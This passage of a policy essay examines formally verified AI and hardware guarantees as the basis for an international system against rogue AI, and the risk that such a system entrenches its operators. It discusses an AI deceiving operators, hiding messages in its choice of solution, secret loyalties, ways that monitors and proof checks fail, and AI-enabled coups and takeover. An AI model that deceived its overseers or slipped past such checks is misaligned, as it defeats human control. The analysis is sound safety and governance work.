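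Publishing the software, as ARIA plans to do with its tools, is therefore much safer than keeping it within an alliance. It doesn't remove the danger, because a rich country could replace its vulnerable systems years before a poor one. A founding coalition that wanted to avoid threatening other countries could pay for them to install the software, and delay protecting its own military networks until they had caught up.

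The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Verified software could make defence easier, but it does little to help states tell the two kinds of weapon apart. The same kernel can protect an insulin pump or a missile launcher, and making a drone impossible to hack also makes it a better weapon. After HACMS succeeded, its researchers studied how to apply the technology to several military systems, including networked weapon systems, according to Fisher and colleagues.

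More kinds of defence therefore need consent than it first appears. A shield that only one bloc can use needs it, but software that protects civilian systems and is open to everyone does not.

### What verified software leaves open

Even if everyone installed verified software, the acute risk period might continue, because many routes to catastrophe do not involve breaking into a computer.

Biological attacks are the clearest case where verified software would not be enough. It could keep hackers out of a DNA synthesis company, and the screening system in Dalrymple and colleagues' example could reject dangerous orders. But neither would stop someone who owned a synthesizer and had a capable AI as an adviser. Vaccines and better ventilation would help, and people could adopt them without restraining anybody, but they are separate from work on software.

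The proofs do not protect against physical attacks. The HACMS red team could not use such attacks, but a saboteur or an autonomous drone could destroy a substation even if its software were perfect.

An AI could cause harm through correct software by deceiving the people who control it. The HACMS researchers proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on any authenticated, well-formed message it received, so it would also carry out a disastrous order that an AI had tricked the operator into sending. Verification can limit the damage, as with the geofence that prevented even an insider from sending the helicopter outside its zone, but no similar restriction can stop voters from believing a lie.

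A rival with a superior AI might not need to attack anything. It could design better weapons, or buy up factories and land until everyone else depended on it, a danger Dalrymple listed in 2022. It could also look for flaws in things the proofs rely on, such as the hardware.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year and that hacking accounts for 2 percentage points of it. The total risk over fifteen years is then about 54%. If verified software eliminated hacking, the risk would fall to about 37%. That reduction would be worth far more than £59 million, but it would not end the acute risk period.

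Closing the remaining routes might require monitoring large training runs or stopping some of them, and hardening would make both more difficult. A verified firewall protects whoever installs it, including a laboratory that is training something dangerous. If every data centre had one, the coalition could no longer shut down India's data centres remotely and would have to negotiate or use physical force.

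But strengthening defences also weakens the case for using force. Self-defence permits only the least harmful method that would work. If Kenya's hospitals can block a rogue AI with their own firewalls, protecting them no longer requires shutting down a data centre in India. A coalition that had never offered Kenya those firewalls could hardly claim that force was its last resort.

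## What publicly checkable proofs can and cannot show

If a coalition went beyond firewalls and restrained other countries, it would be asking them to live with a powerful system in a rival's hands. Supporters of verified AI think a public proof would make this easier to accept, because a country could check the proof itself instead of trusting the owner. Checking the proof would settle the mathematics, but the country would still have to accept several other things.

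### Trust without trusting the owner

India can rely on an American promise only as far as it trusts the American government, whereas a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time, which settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations. It also released a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can run this check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

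Dalrymple wanted governments to be able to do the same with AI. In the 2024 call for proposals on social research, he described the programme's tools as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" that would let many parties verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. This was one reason he required the tools to be open source. People affected by a system would have little reason to trust a check they could not inspect.

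Suppose the United States runs a stabilization system from the Nevada data centre and promises that the system will never switch off a computer that an Indian hospital depends on. India does not believe the promise, so the operators send a proof certificate to New Delhi. A government inspector there runs the certificate through a checker, and it passes. She still has to accept five things before she can tell her minister that the hospitals are safe.

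| What the inspector has to accept | What helps her | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is correct | Several small checkers, some with proofs of their own | Bugs in the software around them |
| The specification means what the operators say it means | An open text and time to read it | Loopholes that make the proof easier |
| The world model fits reality | Cautious models and monitoring | Dangers that nobody modelled |
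| The proved system is the one running | Cryptographic fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs | A different system on the same machines |
| The hardware is honest | Tamper-resistant chips and physical inspection | Hidden alterations and hidden data centres |

### The checker

The checker is the most trustworthy component, because it is small enough for India to write its own. Even so, checkers sometimes accept invalid proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about a simple arithmetic procedure. Both Lean and nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that decides whether a proof is valid. An unrelated bug in a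 week-old version of nanoda let the same error through.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a sign that second checkers are not worth much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. But de Moura noted that the disproof got past both checkers only because of two different bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. An inspector using the current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, so the incident is a better argument for updating the second checker than for giving it up.

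Lean's developers have since added four more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that AI wrote under close human supervision and proved consistent, provided standard set theory is consistent. Another is a translation into a different programming language, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. De Moura expects any remaining errors to be mostly in the compiler and supporting software, which nobody has proved correct.

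Errors can also appear in the display. Marc Ilunga, a security researcher, got Lean to show check marks beside a nonsensical one-page "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) traces this to a function that cuts up text, not to the kernel. The inspector should therefore export the proof and run the kernels on it directly.

Checking a proof can also require a lot of computing resources. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes running out of memory while trying to check the proof and succeeding only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Inspectors who need a developer's hardware to check its proof gain little independence from the developer.

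### The specification

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. The Lean statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the false statement, and someone will eventually ask why.

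In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made the opposite mistake. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis replaced this equation with the condition that the sum of the primes minus the even number equals zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for 20, because 6 − 20 = 0. All six kernels accepted the proof, although 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers in the audit, 6.

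A failed proof can reveal that a statement is too strong, but an error that makes the statement too weak only makes it easier to prove. This is a serious problem for a stabilization system because its builders will badly want a proof. Suppose the specification says that no computer on a list of hospital equipment may lose power, and someone forgets to fill in the list. The specification then has a valid one-line proof but doesn't protect any hospital computers.

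The AI-written proofs of 2026 show how easily people can lose track of exactly what was proved. A Xena post reports that OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its theorems in October, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did. In another project, AI proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. A definition of harm covering eight billion people would be longer than these definitions. It would also be far more contentious, because mathematicians at least agree on what a finite simple group is.

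*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) illustrates how much faster formal proofs can now be written. People needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres, in about 500,000 lines. AI wrote the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Reading has not sped up as much. At 100 lines an hour, a person could read 5,600 lines of definitions in 56 hours, but would need about 65 working years to read 13 million lines of proof. The inspector can leave the proof to the checker, but she has to read the definitions.

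She should also be wary of any English summary. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a text into Lean can change its meaning to get the code accepted. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof of the Navier–Stokes result. If they are right, the Lean check does not show that the written argument is correct, though this would not make the Lean theorem false. The parties to a stabilization system would have to agree that the formal text is the binding one, much as the parties to a treaty agree on which language version prevails.

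ARIA recognizes in its revised thesis that trust ends up concentrated in specifications and assumptions, and its programme is funding tools that help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions in them. But most countries will still depend on somebody else's reading of them. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), admits that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. Kenya might have to rely on India's inspectors in this way. That would still be much better than relying on the AI's owner, because India would have a strong reason to publicize a flaw.

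The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and using it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, complain that the number of machine-written proofs overwhelms the limited human attention this process needs. They go too far in calling automated proof a dead end, since the checker's result is useful even if nobody enjoys reading the proof. But they are right that attention is limited, and a coalition that published 250,000 lines of specification a week before the vote would not really be open, because people would have too little time to read them.

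### The world model

Even with a sound checker and a clear specification, a proof concerns a model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that this would defeat most hopes for verified AI. He pointed to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had used formal verification to rule out failures from bugs in its onboard software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

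Dickson expected the gap to be wider for the dangers that matter most. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He reasoned that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years, starting from measurements that nobody can take.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied that a model does not have to be exact. Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that specifies only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. If the temperature does stay below that limit, engineers can safely build on the model. Formal methods researchers call such a cautious model a sound over-approximation. Martinez Suñe added that the approach aims to limit the probability of harm, not to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Another reader objected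 that a DNA synthesizer needs only a narrower check for dangerous products, not a simulation of the whole body.

These replies answer Dickson's demand for exactness, but a cautious world model can make the system useless. If the model leaves open which Indian data centres serve hospitals, the system cannot prove that switching off any of them is safe, so it never acts. To make it useful, the operators have to narrow the model by asserting that certain data centres serve no hospital, and each assertion could be wrong.

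*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, provides evidence that errors gather in such assumptions. The study examined three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs were in what the developers had taken for granted: the specifications, the verification tools and the unproved code that connected the systems to the outside world.

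Ammann also relied on monitoring. A runtime monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. In one design, engineers prove only that the backup could still recover over the next couple of steps, not that the advanced AI is safe indefinitely. A guarantee that depends on a model needs a monitor, so a critic was unfair to comment that monitoring would be pointless if the developers really had a guarantee. But the method suits a power grid better than a stabilization system. If the stabilization system's backup is to stand down, the world loses its protection against rogue AI whenever the monitor hands over control.

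The critics did not oppose proofs themselves. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he quite liked formal verification but thought many papers claimed too much for it. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour is fundamental, not just practical. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could soundly model human psychology or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

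Ammann's post has a partial answer, which is to require proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or withhold it, so it can't hide a message or a manipulation in its choice of solution. This could work for a well-defined engineering problem, but there would be many acceptable ways to protect the world from rogue AI, and the AI could choose among them.

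Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models, and its help with proofs has come very quickly. But AI writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days is weak evidence that it will soon be able to model a pandemic or the reactions of a government under threat.

### The system that is running

The managers in Nevada could still load a different policy from the one in the certificate. Dickson thought outsiders could not rule this out for an AI they reach over the internet, because they cannot see the machine. ARIA's revised thesis lists this as an open challenge.

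A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, solves part of the problem. It is a short number calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the number. If the certificate gives the fingerprint of the model weights it covers, the inspector can calculate the fingerprint of the weights in Nevada and compare the two. But the United States would be reluctant to show her the weights, because she might copy them.

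A zero-knowledge proof could let the operators keep the weights secret. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or not, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know what colour either one is.

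The operators could likewise prove, without revealing the weights, that they hold weights with a published fingerprint and that those weights pass the checker. The specification and the world model would have to stay public, because India could not use a proof that a secret system obeys secret rules. Such proofs also take far more computation than running the same check openly, and ARIA's revised thesis says that researchers still have to adapt them to this scale.

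Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would apply only to the weights with a particular fingerprint, and the operators could run different ones. To check that they are running the weights the proof covers, an inspector needs information from the hardware.

### Honest hardware

ARIA commissioned a design for hardware that could provide this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Dalrymple and Ammann co-wrote, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can monitor what goes in and out. It uses a secret key to sign statements, for instance that the AI chip is running weights with a certain fingerprint. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases the key and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic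 fuses.

With such chips in Nevada, the inspector could check the signatures from New Delhi. Petrie and colleagues also want the design to be open source, so that India could look for backdoors. They were confident that some version of the idea was feasible, but expected strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. Even then, the chips could not show, for example, whether people using an AI to find software flaws intend to repair them or exploit them.

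India would also have to trust the factory, since the real chips might differ from the published design. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking apart a sample of chips. If the manufacturer had altered 1% of a very large batch, inspectors who dismantled 300 random chips would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If it had altered only one chip in 10,000, their chance would be about 3%, and they would still have to recognize the alteration.

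Signed statements also reveal nothing about chips that the owner has not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate two tasks: confirming that declared computing is what it appears to be, and confirming that no large undeclared computing exists. They describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
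- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

If the six methods failed independently and each missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the methods based on chips and devices until research on them advances substantially. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

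Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Dickson likewise concluded that guarantees about deployed systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, though he doubted that leading AI laboratories would agree to it. Critics and many supporters disagree less on this point than they seem to, since both expect on-site inspections.

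The proof would still make the inspectors' work much easier. They would mainly have to confirm that the seals were intact and the fingerprints matched, rather than judge whether a superhuman AI could be trusted. But the United States could expel them at any time, so the assurance would last only as long as the United States cooperated.

### How much risk a valid proof allows

Suppose every link holds. The specification still has to set a maximum probability of harm, and a limit that sounds strict for one system can be loose for the world. If regulators applied the one-in-ten-thousand limit from Dalrymple's example to each deployment for each year, and operators ran 1,000 independent deployments for ten years, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as:

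```
1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^(1,000 × 10) ≈ 0.63
```

Even if all 1,000 operators held valid certificates, there could still be a 63% chance that at least one system would cause the harm its specification was supposed to prevent. The true chance could be lower, because the certificates give only upper limits. If the deployments shared one world model, their failures might coincide. In the extreme case, the chance of any failure over ten years would be about 0.1%, but a failure would involve all 1,000 systems.

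To keep the total risk for independent deployments to 1%, regulators would have to tighten the yearly limit to about one in a million. They could instead set it at one in 100,000 and allow only 100 deployments, but then someone would have to decide which countries got them. Mathematics can show what each choice implies, but not whether people should accept a 1% risk or who should bear it, so the threshold in the specification is a political choice.

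### Verified conduct and rightful authority

If the inspector accepts all five links and India considers the risk tolerable, she can tell her minister that the system will leave the hospitals alone and will shut down every Indian data centre that exceeds the coalition's limit. That shutdown is exactly what India's parliament rejected. The proof would make the system less frightening, but it would not give the coalition the right to use it against India's data centres.

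In the hardware proposal by Petrie and colleagues, different parties could set the rules that a chip enforces, from its owner alone to a quorum of states. Suppose the United States wrote a rule by itself in one case, and 150 states and India agreed on the same rule, word for word, in another. The specification, world model and certificate could be identical, and the checker would accept the certificate in both cases. The difference in legitimacy comes from how people adopted the rule, which the proof does not cover.

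A proof can show that a system will do only what its specification allows, if the model and the hardware are sound, but not that the system's owners had the right to impose that specification on anyone else. Baker and colleagues make a related point about policy, warning that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose.

Publishing the specification and the proof would still improve India's position. India would know in advance what would trigger a shutdown and could plan its data centres around the limit. The coalition might object that public rules are easier to evade. This could justify keeping some detection methods secret, but not the limit itself.

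India could also contest the rules more effectively. If its experts found that the list omitted a hospital, or that a sequence of permitted actions could cut off a hospital's power, they could publish the counterexample for anyone to check. Ammann's post describes this openness as an advantage over training AI on written principles, because it is often unclear how those principles affect the AI's behaviour. But India would still need a binding right of appeal to get an error corrected.

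The greatest benefit may be that a powerful state could restrain itself credibly. Weak states have good reason to doubt a superpower's promises, because they cannot punish it for breaking them. If the specification forbade the system to interfere with hospitals or elections, and the chips accepted new rules only with several states' signatures, the United States could not quietly drop those limits. It could still leave the arrangement gradually by manufacturing chips without the guarantee processor, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, but other states might notice and would have time to respond.

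How much this restraint would be worth to India would depend on who held the signing keys. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they received an approved update, for example every three months. If only the United States could sign the updates, it could disable every such chip in India by withholding one. If the chips required India's signature for any change to the rules, India could block changes, which no certificate would enable it to do.

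## How a verified system could entrench those who control it

In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple warned that a method for certifying "arbitrary specifications" could support rules that the people affected had no part in writing, and that success would also make misuse easier. In a stabilization system, either problem could entrench the people who write, own or run the system, giving them a lasting advantage over those subject to it.

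Better verification can make this worse, because a system proved to follow its specification will follow a bad specification as reliably as a good one. Suppose the coalition adopts a rule that shuts down Indian data centres above the limit but ignores American ones. Human inspectors might enforce this rule in only seven cases out of ten, because some would take bribes and others would quietly refuse. An unverified AI might misread the rule, or Indian engineers might trick it. A verified system would enforce it almost every time, and the operators could truthfully say that the system had passed every check.

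### Losses that the specification does not count

In Dalrymple's example specification, someone has to decide who belongs to V, the set of people who count, and what "Harmed" means. If V contained only citizens of the coalition's members, the checker would accept a policy that killed citizens of non-members such as India. The founders are unlikely to write anything so blatant, but they might well define harm as death or injury. That definition sounds neutral, yet it omits many of the losses that matter in a contest for power.

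For example, the limit on training might bankrupt an Indian AI company with 3,000 employees, and an American rival might then buy its patents and take over its customers. This would not count as harm under the specification, because nobody would have died. If the definition included loss of income, the chance that even one person in V lost income because of the system would have to stay below one in ten thousand, and hardly any restraint could meet that requirement. The builders therefore need a narrow definition, and whoever drafts it can choose which losses to leave out.

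Outsiders might not notice the choice. Dalrymple conceded in a footnote that even a fully transparent model of something like crime can encode bias in "hard-to-notice ways", through both its structure and its adjustable numbers. For example, a definition that counts a hospital as harmed only if its power fails would not count a Kenyan clinic that closes because an American company has become the only supplier of its diagnostic software and doubled the price.

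### The politics of the "do nothing" baseline

The formula compares the AI's actions with doing nothing, so its baseline is the world as it would be without the system, including who owns the chips, money and patents. Suppose American companies own 70% of the world's AI chips and Kenyan companies own none. If the specification counted economic losses, it would forbid a policy that made the American companies give up a tenth of their chips, but allow one that left Kenyan companies with none, because they had none before.

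A growth forecast that looks like a technical detail can determine whether a country is counted as having lost anything. Kenya, for example, might build its own data centres by 2040 if nobody stopped it. Stopping it would count as a loss against the baseline only if the world model predicts that Kenya would have built them. If the modellers assume that every country keeps its present share of computing power, the model will show no loss to Kenya.

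Forecasts of catastrophe have an even larger effect. Let c be the probability that everyone would die if the AI did nothing, and let p be the probability that the AI harms someone, independently of whether that catastrophe would have happened. The formula ignores victims who would have died anyway, so its requirement becomes:

```
p × (1 − c) < 10⁻⁴
```

The AI's chance of harming someone must stay below one in 10,000 if c is zero, one in 5,000 if c is 50%, and one in 100 if c is 99%. So the system is allowed a higher risk of harming someone when its founders say the world is more dangerous. davidad's rule that a policy must be safe under every forecast in the world model offers some protection. If India could add a more optimistic forecast, the stricter limit based on that forecast would apply.

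There are good reasons to use the baseline anyway. An AI instructed to correct unfair distributions would need a theory of fairness, which its owners would probably supply. Comparing its actions with inaction at least discourages it from remaking society. davidad originally limited this comparison to the years when the system was building infrastructure. But the 2024 formula has no end date, and ARIA's revised thesis still includes harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" as an example of what a specification might limit. Even a temporary baseline would cover the years when the operators decided where to put the infrastructure and who would own it.

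davidad's proposed minimum, that everyone should have the resources for at least their previous standard of living, also takes the present as its reference point. If India's income stayed level while the coalition's grew by 10% a year, the coalition would have 6.7 times its original income after twenty years, and no Indian need have fallen below the minimum. That guarantee would be worth a great deal to poor people. But power depends on relative wealth, because the richer side can outspend the poorer one on weapons, chips and lobbying.

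### Exemptions for the operators' own research

A stabilization system has to keep up with the threats it is supposed to stop, so its operators will want to do AI research that nobody else may do. The specification might limit training runs everywhere but exempt "maintenance of the system". If the Nevada laboratory doubled the size of its largest training run every year under that exemption while everyone else stayed at the limit, its largest run would be about 1,000 times as large as anyone else's after ten years.

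This exemption would be hard to refuse, because the plan relies on further research to end the period of restraint. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation nevertheless understood the plan as "a stable end state", because it does not allow people to automate safety research safely. If the exempt laboratory alone had the AI to do that research, everyone else would remain restrained until the laboratory succeeded, and it would lose its privileges by succeeding.

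The founders could require the laboratory to publish its safety results, admit inspectors from every member state and get outside approval for each large run. This would make it much harder to hide a weapons project by calling it "maintenance". The operators would still gain experience that inspectors cannot get by watching.

### Amendments that need the operators' assent

No specification will stay suitable for decades. Kolly and Segerie expect that people will have to update their recorded preferences whenever the world model gains new concepts, much as programmers adapt old changes to a new version of their code. If these updates need the operators' approval, the operators can keep an advantage by withholding it.

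Suppose the limit covers only data centres on land, because none were in orbit when the founders wrote it, and American companies then start building them there. India and 148 other states want to extend the limit to orbit. If the change requires American consent, they cannot close the gap without it, even though nobody created the gap on purpose.

Ordinary constitutions are more flexible because judges can reinterpret them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which dates from 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied it to a telephone call that federal agents had recorded, without any change to the text. A proof checker cannot reinterpret a specification, so if one defined private messages as papers, telephone calls would remain unprotected until the parties amended it.

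Making every amendment easy would be dangerous too, because a majority could quickly remove the protection for India's hospitals. The founders could require different levels of approval depending on what an amendment does. A simple majority might be enough to relax a restriction or extend it to the operators, while any new power over other countries would need their consent.

### The loss of enforcers who could refuse

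In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Members of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this kind of obstacle. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many people, but AI could do their work.

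Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that they all comply is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for a coup. Secret loyalties could arise inside the companies that build the systems, as Davidson discussed in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*. A proof would help against secret loyalties, because the checker would reject a policy that broke the specification on a hidden master's signal. It would not help against open loyalty, because the specification could require the AI to obey the president. A stabilization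 system could also make exclusive access worse, since part of its purpose might be to stop others from building anything as powerful.

A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that if AI took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, that would suggest alignment was working. The participant also argued that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily also use people to control it. A would-be dictator therefore has a selfish reason to hesitate, but a proof that the AI would obey him would remove that reason.

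Verification could also make refusal more reliable. The founders could forbid the system to arrest legislators or interfere with elections, and it would refuse such orders even when frightened soldiers would obey them. Nobody could have proved in advance that the Alpha unit would refuse. But such a prohibition covers only the abuses that the founders foresaw and were willing to give up.

Power can also become concentrated without a coup. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary, Hadshar expects that an elite with very capable AI could make laws, elections and strikes ineffective while they continued to exist on paper. For example, if AI already maintained the system, a strike by the engineers in Nevada over the treatment of India would make little difference. ARIA raises a similar concern in its revised thesis, asking whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through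 which people now keep those institutions broadly aligned with their interests.

### How long an advantage could last

Dictators eventually die, and their successors often change course. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could make a regime's goals far more durable. An institution could record its goals digitally, store copies in many places and use them to correct errors. It could then rely on AI systems to interpret those goals the same way for as long as it lasted. The researchers conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no outside force disrupted it.

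They show what may be possible, not what is likely. The institution would first need economic and military power that nobody could challenge. A stabilization system might give its operators that power if it restrained everyone else. Verification would also help them preserve their goals, because they could demand a proof that each new version of the system met the old specification.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* roughly estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how well the long run will go, measured as variance in the value of the future. Most of that reduction would come from something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is the author's personal judgement, but it is a reason not to treat entrenchment as a minor side effect of preventing catastrophe.

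A temporary advantage can be used to gain a longer-lasting one. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that could hold on to power for ten years might use that time to build a surveillance network that would keep it in office for another thirty. During those thirty years, it might find a way to stay in power for a century.

### Time limits and renewal

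The plan's main safeguard against entrenchment is the time limit on the high-level policy. For this limit, davidad suggested decades, while Kolly and Segerie suggested a week. Building planetary infrastructure would take far longer than a week, so the operators would have to restart a one-week policy hundreds of times.

The limit is built into the AI's training. The AI earns reward for doing its task, but the reward turns negative if it has not shut down by a deadline. Kolly and Segerie call this a "shutdown timer" and distinguish it from a shutdown button, which people could press at any moment. If the training succeeds, the AI has no reason to keep itself running, but its operators may still have a reason to keep using it, and they could start an identical policy the next day.

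A time limit on the operators would therefore have to be a political rule. The rule could end the system unless its members vote to renew it, or continue the system unless they vote to stop it. This choice makes a large difference when decisions need more than a simple majority. In the table, every decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and the operators and their allies hold 40%.

| | Ends unless two-thirds renew it | Continues unless two-thirds stop it |
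|---|---|---|
| The operators' 40% can | End it | Keep it running |
| The other 60% can | End it | Keep it running |
| If nobody can agree | It ends | It continues |
| Most likely abuse | Threatening to leave the world unprotected | Refusing to give up control |

Under the second rule, the operators could keep the system running even if every other member wanted to end it. The United Nations Security Council created a similar problem in August 1990, when it imposed sanctions on Iraq without an end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States could veto, and most of the sanctions lasted until 2003. The legal scholar David Caron (1993) called this a "reverse veto". The Council has since put expiry dates on some sanctions.

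Requiring renewal protects members much better against entrenchment, but it gives power to anyone willing to let the system lapse. The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia expired every six months unless all the members extended them, and Hungary used the deadlines to demand concessions. If the operators of a stabilization system held 40% of the votes, they could likewise threaten to end the world's protection against rogue AI unless the other members gave them a larger exemption.

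The founders could reduce this danger by having firewalls and other purely protective services continue unless the members stopped them, while the power to shut down other countries' computers would end unless the members renewed it. Nobody could then win concessions by threatening to let protection for Kenya's hospitals lapse, and the operators would need support from outside their own bloc to keep restraining India.

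The restraint could instead end when the danger has passed. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. This suits the purpose of the restraint better than an arbitrary date. But someone has to certify that the risks have gone, and if this requires the operators' consent, the system will continue until they agree to stop it. A fixed renewal date would still be useful as a backstop.

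### What rivals have lost when the system ends

The system's effects would outlast it, even if it ended on time. After twenty years, India would regain the right to train any AI it liked, but it would be in no position to compete. By then many of its researchers might have moved to the United States, its companies might depend on American software, and nobody would have built the chip factories that a growing Indian industry would have needed.

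The gap could widen further in space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make its advantage permanent by seizing unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system. These might include a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. With them, the leader could outgrow everyone else without using military force. The essay recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary.

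A stabilization agreement would need both an expiry date and limits on the advantages operators could gain before then. If operators could claim asteroids during the system's twenty years, the expiry date would do little for anyone else. The agreement could forbid such claims while the restraint lasted and require the operators to share what they had learned when it ended. They would be most tempted to break that promise at the end, when they had the most to lose by keeping it. It would be safer to make them deposit their research every year, in encrypted form, with several states that could jointly unlock it once the system expired.

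### What the other safeguards assume

Shared keys prevent any one holder from changing the rules alone, but they protect against entrenchment only if the holders have different interests. If nine rich countries held the keys and all benefited from a limit on everyone else's AI, they could agree to keep the limit forever.

Open specifications make it harder to hide an exemption. If the text exempts "maintenance of the system", India can object before deployment and demand a stricter definition. But India may not have the power to get one, and it can't learn from the text what the laboratory later does under the exemption.

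Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports a proposal to train government AI to follow the law rather than just instructions. If a president ordered such a system to detain legislators illegally, it would refuse, which would replace some of the protection that human enforcers now provide. This protection depends on the person giving the orders not controlling the law. In March 1933, Germany's Enabling Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, and a law-following AI might have obeyed those laws. The designers of an international system would also have to decide whose law it follows, since Indian citizens, for example, cannot vote in American elections.

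Independent reviewers could catch a biased definition of harm or a world model that froze Kenya's growth. They would need access to the exempt laboratory, money that the operators could not cut off, and the power to make binding decisions. They would also need expertise, which may be the hardest to secure. If only the operators may work on the most advanced AI, most of the people who understand it will be their current or former employees. The founders could pay for engineers from other countries to work in the laboratory for a few years and then join the reviewing body.

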